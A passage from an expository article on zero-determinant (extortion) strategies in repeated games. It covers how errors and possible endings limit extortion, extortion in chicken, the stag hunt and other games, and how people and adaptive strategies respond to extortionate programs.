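Suppose instead that X sees everything correctly but makes the wrong move with probability η (a "trembling hand"). The payoffs depend on the actual moves, so they remain T, R, P and S. If X intends to cooperate with probability p, it cooperates with probability η + (1 − 2η)p. This is never below η, so X cannot enforce l = P, which requires it never to cooperate after mutual defection.

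X can still earn less than Y when both make errors equally often. Suppose Y tries to defect in every round and cooperates only by accident, with probability η. X cooperates at least that often after every outcome, and more often after exploiting Y, since an extortioner has to reward cooperation. X therefore cooperates more often than Y overall and earns less.

With the usual payoffs, χ = 3 and η = 0.05, slips raise X's lowest possible baseline from 1 to 1.325. At that baseline, a Y that tries to defect in every round outscores X by 0.14 per round if it slips as often as X, and by 0.25 if it never slips.

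### How far the baseline must rise

When players misread moves, the four equations also give the smallest distance Δ between the baseline and P_E. Solving the DC and DD equations for p4 gives

p4 = φ(χ − 1)Δ − φη[(T_E − P_E) + χ(P_E − S_E)] / (1 − 2η)

The first term is the chance of cooperation that the baseline calls for after mutual defection. The second is a correction for the cooperation that X's misreadings already cause. Since p4 can't be negative,

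Δ ≥ η[(T_E − P_E) + χ(P_E − S_E)] / [(1 − 2η)(χ − 1)]

The CC and CD equations give a matching upper limit, because p1 can't exceed 1:

R_E − l ≥ η[χ(T_E − R_E) + (R_E − S_E)] / [(1 − 2η)(χ − 1)]

X can meet the remaining conditions by choosing a small enough φ. Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021) derive the same two limits in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*.

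For a small χ, the lower limit on the baseline can exceed the upper limit, which leaves no possible baseline, so errors also set a minimum extortion factor. The next table applies these formulas to the usual payoffs. The last two columns assume that X uses χ = 3 with its lowest possible baseline.

| η | Smallest χ | Range of Δ for χ = 3 | X's lead if Y always cooperates | Y's lead if Y always defects |
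| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Any above 1 | 0 to 2 | 1.82 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.04 to 1.88 | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 0.19 to 1.41 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 2.16 | 0.41 to 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 0.15 | 6.51 | None | – | – |

X loses the guarantee as soon as the error rate η is above zero, but the amount by which X can trail grows gradually with η. If players misread one move in a hundred, X can trail by at most 0.03 per round and can still lead by 1.73. Above an error rate of about 17%, X can't force any relation in which the two payoffs rise together.

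Raising the extortion factor χ doesn't bring the baseline back to P_E. As χ grows without limit, the smallest Δ approaches η(P_E − S_E)/(1 − 2η), which is about 0.06 for η = 0.05.

### The low-error case

Hao and colleagues illustrate their limits with the payoffs T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5. In their low-error case η is 0.06, so the expected payoffs are 1.88, 0.91, 0.12 and −0.41. For χ = 3 the limits work out as

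- Δ ≥ 0.06 × (1.76 + 3 × 0.53) / (0.88 × 2) = 0.11
- Δ ≤ 0.79 − 0.06 × (3 × 0.97 + 1.32) / (0.88 × 2) = 0.65

At the lower end, for example, X can play (0.894, 0.413, 0.381, 0). Because p4 is zero, X never cooperates after defecting and seeing a defection. It still cooperates after about 2% of real mutual defections, because it misreads 6% of them and then cooperates with probability 0.381. If Y always defects, X earns 0.10 per round and Y earns 0.19. If Y always cooperates, X earns 1.18 and Y earns 0.55. Y can therefore beat X by always defecting, but it then earns 0.36 less per round than it would by always cooperating.

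The smallest possible χ in this case is 1.45. Hao and colleagues give 1.78, which they found by a numerical search. Their figure is too high, as a strategy with χ = 1.6 shows. Take l = 0.5 and φ = 0.3, which gives approximately (0.985, 0.006, 0.904, 0.015):

| Y's behaviour | s_X | s_Y | (s_X − 0.5) / (s_Y − 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperates | 0.987 | 0.805 | 1.6 |
| Always defects | 0.084 | 0.240 | 1.6 |

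All four probabilities are between 0 and 1 and satisfy the four equations, so the relation holds against every other opponent too. Mamiya and colleagues' general formula for the smallest χ also gives 1.45. It isn't clear where 1.78 came from. The formulas for p1 and p2 in the paper have a wrong sign that would make both probabilities larger than 1 even without errors, so the search can't have used them as printed.

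### Control without a guarantee, or a guarantee without control

Even with errors, X can ensure by always defecting that it never loses. In each round, either X gets T_E and Y gets S_E, or both get P_E, so Y is never ahead. Mamiya and Ichinose checked this by playing always-defect against 1,000 random strategies, at error rates up to 0.3. Always-defect outscored every opponent except at the point (P_E, P_E), where the two tied.

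Always-defect still forces a linear relation between the payoffs, but the line slopes downwards, as it does without errors. With T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.5 and η = 0.1, the relation is s_X + 2.4 s_Y = 0.51. With errors, X can no longer both force the payoffs to rise together and guarantee that it never trails Y.

Without errors, X had many other memory-one strategies that never lose, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. When players misread moves, all such strategies end in permanent defection:

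1. X must not keep cooperating against a constant defector. The chance of cooperating after mutual defection, ηp3 + (1 − η)p4, must therefore be zero, which means p3 = p4 = 0.
2. Once X has defected, it never cooperates again.
3. Unless p1 and p2 are both 1, X has some chance of defecting after every round of cooperation, so it defects sooner or later. If p1 and p2 are both 1, X repeats its opening move forever, and it avoids losing only if that move was a defection.

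Tit-for-tat is fair when players see every move correctly, but errors can make it extortionate. Mamiya and Ichinose show that, in general, tit-for-tat forces no linear relation when players misread moves. It does so only when T + S = R + P, as in their example. There, with η = 0.1, tit-for-tat forces a relation with l = 0.5 and χ = 1.74, which makes it a weak extortioner. Against a constant cooperator, the tit-for-tat player X defects in the 10% of rounds when it wrongly sees a defection, and earns 0.90 to Y's 0.73. Against a constant defector, X cooperates in 10% of rounds and earns 0.10 to Y's 0.27.

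Hao and colleagues describe X's choice of Δ as a trade-off between controlling the payoffs and dominating the opponent. The formulas show the price of each option. In the low-error case, these are the smallest factors that X can use with four different baselines:

| Δ | Smallest χ | Y's lead if Y always defects | X's lead if Y always cooperates | What Y gains by always cooperating instead of always defecting |
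| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 12.3 | 0.06 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.11 | 3.0 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 0.20 | 1.95 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.38 | 1.45 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

X can reduce its largest possible loss by lowering the baseline, but then it has to use a larger factor, which leaves Y with less reason to cooperate. With Δ = 0.05, Y gives up only 0.10 per round by always defecting, and might accept that loss if it cares even slightly about winning.

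### Knowing the error rate

Hao and colleagues point out that X has to know how often errors happen, since η appears in all four equations. Suppose X ignores errors and plays (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), the strategy with χ = 3 and l = 1, when η is really 0.05. With the usual payoffs, the results are

| Y's behaviour | s_X | s_Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperates | 3.63 | 1.77 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 2.56 | 1.59 |
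| Always defects | 1.17 | 1.30 |

These three points don't lie on a line. The line through the top and bottom rows would give X 2.72 against the coin-tosser rather than 2.56, and its slope corresponds to a factor of 5.2 instead of 3. X still does well against a cooperator, but it no longer controls the relation between the payoffs, and it loses to the constant defector by 0.13.

They also suggest that X could study Y's behaviour and change its own strategy to avoid losing, for example by switching to always-defect after a long run of apparent defections. This would limit X's loss against a constant defector, but X's strategy would then depend on more than the previous round, so the proof that it forces a linear relation would no longer apply.

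### Games that may end

Now suppose there are no errors, but the game continues after each round only with probability w. A match lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. The payoffs s_X and s_Y are the players' expected total payoffs in a match, each divided by this average length.

To find what X can force, suppose X and Y play many matches in a row. After each round, the same match continues with probability w and X uses p1, p2, p3 or p4. With probability 1 − w a new match begins, and X cooperates with its opening probability, p0. For example, after mutual defection, X's chance of cooperating in the next round is wp4 + (1 − w)p0. Over the whole series, X must switch from cooperation to defection about as often as it switches back, so the earlier equations hold with these blended probabilities on the left.

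With l = P, the DD equation becomes

wp4 + (1 − w)p0 = 0

This requires p4 = 0 and p0 = 0, so a strong extortioner has to open with defection, as *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* shows. In an endless game, the opening move didn't matter for strong extortion. The possible ending causes no contradiction, because it mixes p4 with p0, which X is free to set to zero. Misreading does cause one, because it mixes p4 with p3, which an extortioner needs to be positive.

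The table compares the three disturbances:

| Disturbance | X's chance of cooperating after mutual defection | Can it be zero for an extortioner? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X misreads Y's moves | (1 − η)p4 + ηp3 | No |
| X makes the wrong move | (1 − 2η)p4 + η | No |
| The game may end | wp4 + (1 − w)p0 | Yes, if X opens with defection |

The proof that a strong extortioner never scores less than Y also carries over, provided that T + S ≥ 2P, because the proof uses only the sum of the two payoffs in each round. In a single match X could still fall behind by bad luck, for instance if the match ends just after Y exploits X. X can prevent this by choosing the largest φ that the usual payoffs allow, which makes p2 = 0. X then starts cooperating only after it has exploited Y, and stops as soon as Y exploits it.

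### The shortest game that allows extortion

For χ = 3, l = 1 and the usual payoffs, the equations for the other three outcomes are

- wp1 = 1 − 4φ
- wp2 = 1 − 13φ
- wp3 = 7φ

Since p1 can't exceed 1, φ must be at least (1 − w)/4. Since p2 can't be negative, φ can be at most 1/13. Both bounds can hold only if (1 − w)/4 ≤ 1/13, so w must be at least 9/13, or about 0.69. The condition on p3 is weaker. An extortioner with a factor of 3 therefore needs matches that last at least 3.25 rounds on average.

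This threshold is the same for every baseline from P to R. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* derives it for the two ends of the range, l = P and l = R, and Mamiya and colleagues proved it for the baselines in between. The condition is

(1 − w) × M ≤ (χ − 1)(R − P)

where M is the larger of χ(T − P) + (P − S) and (T − R) + χ(R − S). The baseline l does not appear in it. With χ = 3 and the usual payoffs, M is 13 and the right side is 4, which gives w ≥ 9/13 again.

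This is because X can adjust its opening move to the baseline. When w is exactly 9/13, X's four probabilities must be (1, 0, 7/9, 0) for every baseline, and only the opening differs. X opens with defection for l = 1, tosses a fair coin for l = 2 and opens with cooperation for l = 3.

In the shortest game that allows χ = 3, a strong extortioner, a weak extortioner and a generous player all use the same rule after round one. X enforces the same linear relations between the two players' payoffs as in the endless game, so the payoffs against an opponent who always cooperates or always defects are also the same.

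For other factors, the usual payoffs give these limits:

| w | Average rounds per match | Smallest χ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.31 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.03 |

At w = 0.5 or below, X can't force any relation with a finite χ above 1. The threat of grim trigger also becomes just strong enough to deter a constant defector at w = 0.5. In Axelrod's second tournament, which had much longer matches, the smallest χ X could force would have been about 1.01, so the chance of the match ending hardly limited extortion.

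Short games therefore restrict weak and strong extortion equally, because both need the same w for a given χ.

### Errors in games that may end

When players misread moves and the game may also end, the DD equation for l = P_E becomes

w[ηp3 + (1 − η)p4] + (1 − w)p0 = 0

Now p0, p3 and p4 all have to be zero, and the DC equation fails as before. Opening with defection doesn't rescue strong extortion.

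Weak extortion remains possible, but it needs larger factors than with either disturbance alone. Mamiya and colleagues calculated the smallest χ for a game with expected payoffs T_E = 1.5, R_E = 1, P_E = 0 and S_E = −0.5:

| | η = 0 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w = 1 | Any above 1 | 1.57 | 3.00 | 13.0 |
| w = 0.9 | 1.24 | 1.97 | 3.97 | 33.0 |
| w = 0.8 | 1.57 | 2.57 | 5.73 | None |
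| w = 0.5 | 5.00 | 13.0 | None | None |

Mamiya and Ichinose kept the expected payoffs fixed as η rose, so the underlying payoffs had to change. This makes errors look less harmful than they would be in a game with fixed underlying payoffs. If the underlying payoffs are instead 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, the smallest χ for η = 0.2 in an endless game is 15 rather than 3. Their earlier paper used exactly this case, with the extortionate strategy (1, 0.86, 0.14, 0). Because p1 = 1 and p4 = 0 are both at their limits, the strategy's only possible baseline is l = 0.5.

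The two disturbances affect X's options in different ways. If X opens with defection, the lowest baseline for a given χ depends on η but not on w. A lower w makes some factors impossible, but for those that remain it doesn't push the baseline any further from P_E. With the usual payoffs and χ = 3, the formula that Mamiya and colleagues derived gives these thresholds:

| η | Smallest w | Average rounds per match | Lowest Δ |
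| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.69 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 3.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 4.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.93 | 14 | 0.41 |

Mamiya and colleagues conclude that payoff-controlling strategies would have difficulty existing in the real world because real interactions are often noisy. That is fair for games with error rates of 10% or more, but at an error rate of 1%, X can use any extortion factor χ above about 1.4 in matches that average ten rounds. With χ = 3, X would risk trailing a constant defector by only 0.03 points per round.

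## Baselines in other two-player games

In the prisoner's dilemma, P is the payoff from mutual defection, the maximin payoff, and the lowest baseline that X can force. An extortioner who sets l = P therefore gets several kinds of protection at once. In other games these three payoffs can differ, and X has to choose which protection to give up. Players make no errors in the games below, which are infinitely repeated unless stated otherwise.

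### Chicken

In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve (C) or drive on (D). Swerving alone is humiliating, but a crash is worse. The payoffs satisfy T > R > S > P, and Roemheld uses 7, 6, 2 and 0:

| | Y swerves | Y drives on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| X drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A driver who always swerves earns 6 or 2 in each round, so the maximin payoff is 2, while mutual defection pays 0. Roemheld considers the maximin payoff the natural baseline for extortion. With l = 2, X can force any factor. For χ = 10 and the largest possible φ, 1/50, X plays (0.28, 0, 0.1, 0.36), with these results:

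| Y's behaviour | s_X | s_Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always swerves | 6.88 | 2.49 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 3.61 | 2.16 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 |
| Always drives on | 0.53 | 1.85 |

In the last row, X swerves with probability 0.36 after a crash and always drives on after swerving alone. X therefore swerves in 9 rounds out of 34, which gives X 18/34 points per round and Y 63/34. Both scores are below 2, but X's shortfall is ten times Y's, and the extortioner X earns 1.32 points per round less than Y.

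Roemheld notes that X can avoid this defeat by lowering the baseline to P and accepting an upper limit on the factor χ. With l = P = 0, the relation is s_X = χ s_Y. No outcome gives the players a negative combined payoff, so neither average can be negative and X never earns less than Y. But a Y who always swerves earns at least 2, and X can never earn more than 7, so χ can't exceed 3.5.

The earlier test for which relations X can force gives the same limit. Ueda (2023), in *On the implementation of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, states this test for games with any finite number of moves. With l = 0 and χ = 3, driving on puts X one point above the target if Y swerves and exactly on it if both crash. With χ = 4, driving on leaves X one point below the target if Y swerves, so X has no way to make up a shortfall.

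At the limit, χ = 3.5, X can play (1/3, 0, 0, 0). X soon drives on forever, and the payoffs fall on the line from (0, 0) to (7, 2). Always defecting forces the same line, so X's strategy adds nothing to it.

*Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games* (2014) uses the mutual-defection payoff as the baseline for extortion in all symmetric games, including chicken, and states that extortion strategies exist when the scale φ is small enough. In this game they exist only for extortion factors up to 3.5, because above that p3 is negative however small φ is.

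For baselines between 0 and 2, the limit is (7 − l)/(2 − l). The last two columns of this table use χ = 3:

| l | Largest χ | X's lead if Y always swerves | Y's lead if Y always drives on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.5 | 4.62 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 3.85 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 11 | 3.46 | 0.79 |
| 2 | No limit | 3.08 | 1.05 |
| 6 | No limit | 0 | 3.16 |

The limit on χ reduces X's payoff only slightly against an opponent who gives in. With l = 0 and χ = 3, a Y who always swerves earns 2.31 and X earns 6.92. To get the same payoffs with l = 2, X would need χ = 16.

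At l = 0, X gives up a different protection, the guarantee of earning at least 2. If Y always drives on, both players earn 0, although X could have earned 2 by always swerving. No strategy in chicken can guarantee both that X earns at least 2 and that X never trails, because against a Y who always drives on, X can earn 2 only by swerving in practically every round, and Y then earns 7. In the prisoner's dilemma, strong extortion gives both kinds of guarantee.

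### The stag hunt

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag counts as cooperation. The payoffs satisfy R > T ≥ P > S, so mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both. Roemheld's payoffs are R = 10, T = 8, P = 8 and S = 0, so a hare is worth 8 whatever the other hunter does.

The mutual defection payoff, the maximin payoff and the lowest baseline are all 8 here, but X can still earn less than its opponent because T + S is less than 2P. Roemheld's extortioner with l = 8 and χ = 10 plays (0.82, 0.92, 0.8, 0) and earns 5.74 against a coin-tosser, which earns 7.77. A higher baseline doesn't help, because a constant defector would then beat X.

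X can't earn more than R in any stag hunt, so extortion gives X a lead over Y but lowers X's own score. Against a constant cooperator, this extortioner earns 9.63 and Y earns 8.16. X leads by 1.47 but would have earned 10 by cooperating.

Some stag hunts allow strong extortion. With R = 10, T = 8, P = 3 and S = 0, T + S is larger than 2P and an extortioner with l = 3 never trails its opponent. With χ = 3, it earns 9 against a constant cooperator, who earns 5. Both earn less than the 10 they would each get from mutual cooperation.

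The limits at the top of the range mirror those in chicken. With Roemheld's payoffs, X can also force baselines between 8 and 10, but only with χ at most l/(l − 8), which is 9 for l = 9 and 5 for l = 10. A constant defector always earns 8, so a larger factor would require X to earn less than 0, which is impossible. At l = 10 and χ = 5, X can force the line by always cooperating.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt (Roemheld) |
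| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff from mutual defection | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Maximin payoff | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Lowest baseline X can force | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Lowest baseline that allows any χ | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Baseline at which X never trails | 1 | 0 | None |

### The battle of the sexes

In the battle of the sexes, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but each prefers a different event. In Roemheld's version, X gets 5 and Y gets 3 if they meet at X's favourite, these payoffs are reversed if they meet at Y's favourite, and each gets 1 if they go to different events.

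Ueda's test still applies, even though neither move is cooperation or defection. It requires that one of X's moves never leave X below the target and that the other never leave X above it. If the players miss each other, X's payoff minus the target is (1 − χ)(1 − l) whichever event X chose, so this difference must be zero. When χ differs from 1, the baseline l must therefore be 1. X is then 4 − 2χ points above the target when they meet at X's favourite event and 2 − 4χ points above it when they meet at Y's. The first number must not be negative and the second must not be positive, so χ can be anything from 1/2 to 2.

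X can again enforce the largest factor trivially, since always going to its own favourite forces s_X − 1 = 2(s_Y − 1). Y's best reply is to go there too, which gives X 5 and Y 3.

If missing each other at one's own favourite is still worth 1 but missing each other at the other player's favourite is worth 0, X can no longer force any factor above 1. X can still force χ = 1 and factors below 1, although Roemheld concludes that only χ = 1 remains. With l = 1 and χ = 0.75, for example, going to X's own favourite puts X 2.5 points above the target if the players meet and exactly on target if they miss each other. Going to Y's favourite leaves X 1 point short if they meet and 0.25 points short if they miss. X can therefore force this relation, though Y gains more than X from every improvement.

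Roemheld also finds no equalizers in this game. *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games* (2025) reaches almost the same conclusion for a version in which Y gets 1 if both choose X's favourite, 2 if both choose Y's, and 0 if their choices differ. In that version, X can hold Y's payoff only at 2/3. X can do this by choosing its own favourite with probability 2/3 in every round, regardless of earlier rounds, which makes both of Y's options worth 2/3.

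The battle of the sexes makes it harder to say what "scoring more" means. In the three symmetric games, swapping the players' moves swaps their payoffs, so it is natural to measure both players on the same scale. When the players want different things, the comparison depends on the units chosen for each. If we double all of Y's payoffs, Y's preferences and choices don't change, but the relation s_X − 1 = 2(s_Y − 1) becomes s_X − 1 = s_Y − 2. X's strategy still controls the payoffs as before, but it no longer counts as extortion, because the factor has fallen from 2 to 1 and X now always trails by a point.

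Payoff control doesn't require a symmetric game. Ueda proves that X has a payoff-controlling strategy in every two-player game with a non-trivial potential function, a single function that gives any player's gain from changing its own move. The battle of the sexes has such a function. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee a factor above 1.

### Games with many levels of giving

In the donation game, a player either gives or doesn't. *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* studies a continuous version, in which each player chooses a level s between 0 and a maximum K. Giving s costs the giver c(s) and brings the other player a benefit b(s), which is larger than the cost. It might seem that X would need a full range of responses to control an opponent with infinitely many options. In fact, X can force the extortion relation by giving only 0 or K. If Y has just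 given y, X gives K with probability

p(y) = [b(y) + χc(y) + (χ − 1)l] / [χb(K) + c(K)]

X needs a response to every level that Y might choose, but its own moves can stay this crude. The baseline l can be anything from 0 to b(K) − c(K). If neither player gives anything, both get 0, which is also the maximin payoff. So at l = 0 the extortioner secures the maximin payoff and never earns less than Y.

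The highest possible baseline can be below what two players could earn by both giving less than the maximum. In the paper's example, c(s) = 2s, b(s) = 5(1 − e^(−2s)) and K = 2. Benefits flatten out while costs keep rising, so two players earn only 0.91 each if both give the maximum, but 2.39 each if both give about 0.80. X can't set a baseline above 0.91. Two generous players with that baseline would each earn 0.91, and either could improve both payoffs by giving less. Mutual generosity therefore need not be an equilibrium here, although it can be in the two-move game.

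The best reply to extortion changes as well. With l = 0 and χ = 3, the formula gives these payoffs:

| What Y gives every round | Chance that X gives 2 | s_X | s_Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.47 | 2.11 | 0.70 |
| 0.91 | 0.51 | 2.13 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.43 |

For every χ, Y does best by giving about 0.91, less than half the maximum. Full cooperation is worse for both players, because the last units Y gives reduce Y's payoff by more than they raise X's.

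X can do better by responding with a fixed level of giving instead of choosing randomly between 0 and 2. If Y gives 0.80, X gives about 0.39 every time. X then earns 3.23 and Y earns 1.08. The ratio is still three to one, but both earn about 50% more than under the two-level strategy. Small, steady gifts are more efficient here because the first units bring the largest benefit.

If the game may end, the required continuation probability for χ = 3 and K = 2 is 0.90, which gives about ten rounds on average. As in the prisoner's dilemma, an extortioner with the lowest baseline must give nothing in the first round.

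### Taking turns

Animals that groom each other or share food often take turns, so one animal's move may be a response to the other's. McAvoy and Hauert (2016), in *Autocratic strategies for alternating games*, show that a player can still control payoffs when moves alternate. If the players strictly alternate and the game never ends, X can use the same strategy as when they move simultaneously.

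If the game may end, whoever moves first pays first. Take b = 3, c = 1 and a continuation probability of 0.9, and let X start. If both always cooperate, X earns 0.89 per round and Y earns 1.11, although each gift is worth the same to either player. A single baseline no longer suits both players, so McAvoy and Hauert give each its own:

s_X − l_X = χ(s_Y − l_Y)

X's strategy is extortionate when χl_Y = l_X, which reduces the relation to s_X = χs_Y. It is generous when l_X and l_Y are the payoffs the players would get if both always cooperated fully.

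The players might also move in random order, with X moving in a share ω of the rounds. To force s_X = χs_Y in the endless donation game, X then needs

ω ≥ (b + χc) / [(χ + 1)(b + c)]

With b = 3 and c = 1, X must make at least 37.5% of the moves for χ = 3, and at least half of them for χ = 1. If X moves half the time, one suitable strategy for χ = 3 cooperates with probability 0.8 after X's own gift, 0.72 after Y's gift, and 0 after any defection. If Y always gives, X earns 1.2 and Y earns 0.4.

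X needs enough moves because it controls payoffs by giving and withholding. McAvoy and Hauert point out that low-ranking male chimpanzees groom high-ranking ones more often than the reverse, so the subordinate animal may have more payoff-controlling strategies than the dominant one.

Strong extortion survives random turns, because no move gives the players a negative combined payoff.

### Two firms in one market

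In Cournot competition, firms choose how much of the same good to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) proves that a firm in the repeated game can guarantee itself the average profit of its competitors. With two firms, X therefore always earns exactly as much as Y.

For example, let the price be 13 minus total output, but never below 0, and let each unit cost 1 to make. Each firm can produce up to 13 units. X can switch between two quantities:

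- **6 units.** X never earns less than Y. If Y produces y units and the price is above zero, X's lead is (6 − y)².
- **13 units.** The price falls to zero and both firms lose 1 on every unit. X produces at least as much as Y, so X never loses less.

By balancing the two, X can keep the average profits equal. This strategy never loses, but it isn't extortion. The paper shows that a firm switching between two quantities can make the profits rise and fall together only if χ = 1, or if χ is below 1 and the baseline is at most 0.

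The example shows why χ can't be above 1. Suppose X tries χ = 2. If l is 0 or more, Y can produce 13 units, so that Y loses 13 and X loses at most 13. X should lose about twice as much as Y, so any quantity X chooses leaves it ahead of its target, and X can never correct this. If l is below 0, Y can always choose a quantity that gives Y zero profit and X zero or less, which leaves X short of its target.

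This depends on how much a firm can produce. If neither firm could make more than 12 units, Y alone couldn't push the price below cost. X could then force s_X = 2s_Y by switching between 0 and 8 units.

In the paper's simulations, the equal-profit strategy promotes collusion when X faces one firm that learns from its results. Since the two profits are always equal, the learner can raise its own only by raising both. Against two learning firms, the strategy no longer promotes collusion.

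## How people, evolving populations and learning programs respond to extortion

A strong extortioner never scores less than its opponent, but it doesn't necessarily earn the most points. A strategy with a higher baseline loses X points against opponents who ignore its moves and gains X points against those who reciprocate, so the baseline that earns the most points depends on how opponents respond.

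### Giving in or refusing

Press and Dyson described an "evolutionary" opponent, who adjusts its own strategy to raise its score and takes X's behaviour as given. Always cooperating is the best reply to an extortioner, so this opponent ends up cooperating. They also described an opponent with a "theory of mind", who knows that X chose its strategy and could change it. This opponent may refuse to cooperate in the hope that X will lower χ, much as people reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game.

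Refusing extortion can increase Y's total payoff. With l = 1 and χ = 3, Y earns 1.91 per round by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting, so refusing lowers Y's payoff by 0.91 per round and X's by 2.73. If X then switches to a generous strategy, Y earns 3 by cooperating, 1.09 more than by cooperating with the extortionate strategy. Y would then recover the points lost in ten rounds of refusal within nine rounds. If X never switches, Y does not recover them.

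### Unbending strategies

Chen and Fu reversed the roles by fixing Y's strategy and letting X adapt. They call Y's strategy unbending if a strong extortioner's payoff against it falls as χ rises and doesn't depend on the scale φ. X then earns the most by lowering χ towards 1, where both players earn the same.

For example, let Y play a generous strategy with baseline 3 and factor 2. X's strategy forces s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1), and Y's forces s_Y − 3 = 2(s_X − 3). Solving the two equations gives

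s_X = (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1)

X earns nearly 3 when χ is just above 1, 2.33 when χ = 2 and 2.05 when χ = 10. On a graph of the payoffs, raising χ rotates X's line so that it crosses Y's line at a lower point, where both players earn less.

The next table gives the payoff of an extortioner with l = 1 against this opponent and three others. The PSO Gambler is the strategy (1, 0.5217, 0, 0.1205), which researchers found with particle swarm optimisation, a computer search method.

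| Y's strategy | X's payoff with χ = 2 | χ = 3 | χ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always-cooperate | 3.50 | 3.73 | 4.13 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.25 | 2.36 | 2.56 |
| PSO Gambler | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.84 |
| Generous, factor 2 | 2.33 | 2.20 | 2.05 |

Win-stay lose-shift cooperates after every mutual defection, so X can exploit it repeatedly. The Gambler cooperates after only 12% of mutual defections. A greedier X defects more often after mutual cooperation, and once X and the Gambler reach mutual defection, they stay there for about eight rounds on average. Chen and Fu found that win-stay lose-shift is unbending only in games where T + S is less than 2P.

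They also proved that every payoff-controlling strategy with a factor above 1 and a baseline above P is unbending. Weak extortion with a raised baseline is therefore a defence against strong extortion. If Y uses a baseline of l = 2 and a factor of 3, a strong extortioner earns 1.75 with χ = 3, and its payoff rises towards 2 as χ falls towards 1.

X can also gain by raising its baseline l instead of lowering χ. Against the generous opponent in the table, X with χ = 3 earns 2.2 when l = 1, 2.6 when l = 2 and 3 when l = 3.

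Until X adapts, Y earns less by standing firm than by giving in. Against χ = 3, the generous player earns 1.40 and the Gambler 1.30, while a player who gave in would earn 1.91. Chen and Fu assume that X eventually gives way, just as Press and Dyson assumed that Y would, and neither assumption follows from the payoffs. When Chen and Fu let both players adapt, Y could still bring about a fair split as long as its strategy remained partly unbending.

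X's learning can also go wrong. In a donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, Chen and Fu paired a learning X with fixed opponents. Like the Gambler, these opponents always cooperate after mutual cooperation and never cooperate after exploiting X. Against some of them, X learned either to reward cooperation every time or to defect forever, depending on where it started.

### Experiments with people

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, students played against a computer program that was either extortionate or generous. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, the students played 60 rounds for real money, with payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. The experimenters told them only that they would face the same opponent for many rounds, not that it was a program.

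Every extortioner outscored its human opponent, but the extortioners earned less than the generous programs. Many students refused to cooperate fully, which lowered their own earnings but lowered the extortioner's by more.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, got the opposite result. They used two of the same strategies, the extortionate (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) and the generous (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11), both with a factor of 3, and had half of their 64 students face each one. But these students played at least 500 rounds, knew that their opponent was a fixed computer program, and had pen and paper to record each round.

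| | Extortionate program (l = 1) | Generous program (l = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program's points per round | 2.94 | 2.26 |
| Student's points per round | 1.70 | 2.75 |
| Student's cooperation rate, all rounds | 68% | 65% |
| Student's cooperation rate, first 100 rounds | 56% | 51% |
| Student's cooperation rate, last 100 rounds | 76% | 72% |

Half of the extortioners averaged more than 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. The extortioners' average surplus over P was 2.8 times the students', close to the factor of 3 that the programs were meant to enforce.

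The two experiments differ mainly in how much people cooperated with the extortioner. According to Xu and colleagues, people in the 2014 experiment cooperated half as often with extortioners as with generous players. In Xu and colleagues' own experiment, people cooperated about equally often with both.

If Y cooperates at random in 80% of rounds, the generous program earns 2.68 and the extortionate program earns 3.32. If Y cooperates with the extortionate program in only 40% of rounds, that program earns 2.28, less than the generous program earns at 80%. The extortionate program needs Y to cooperate in about 55% of rounds to match the generous program's 2.68.

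Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for their students' greater willingness to cooperate. People may care less about fairness when they know they are playing against a machine. They may also need many rounds to discover that cooperating earns more in the long run, because defecting always earns more in the current round. The experiment changed both the length of the game and what the students knew about their opponent, so it can't separate the two effects. Their 2016 article, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, concludes that extortion does better when the game is long enough and people know that the opponent is a computer.

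A student who believes that the opponent is a person can also hope to teach it a lesson by refusing, which wouldn't work on a fixed program. Press and Dyson's two opponents differ in the same way, although the experiments weren't designed to test this difference.

Xu and colleagues kept the 2014 experiment's labels, in which "strong" means a large factor, not a low baseline. Both experiments tested only the two ends of the baseline's range, l = P and l = R, so there is no direct evidence on how people respond to weak extortion with a baseline between them.

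### Rewards and power

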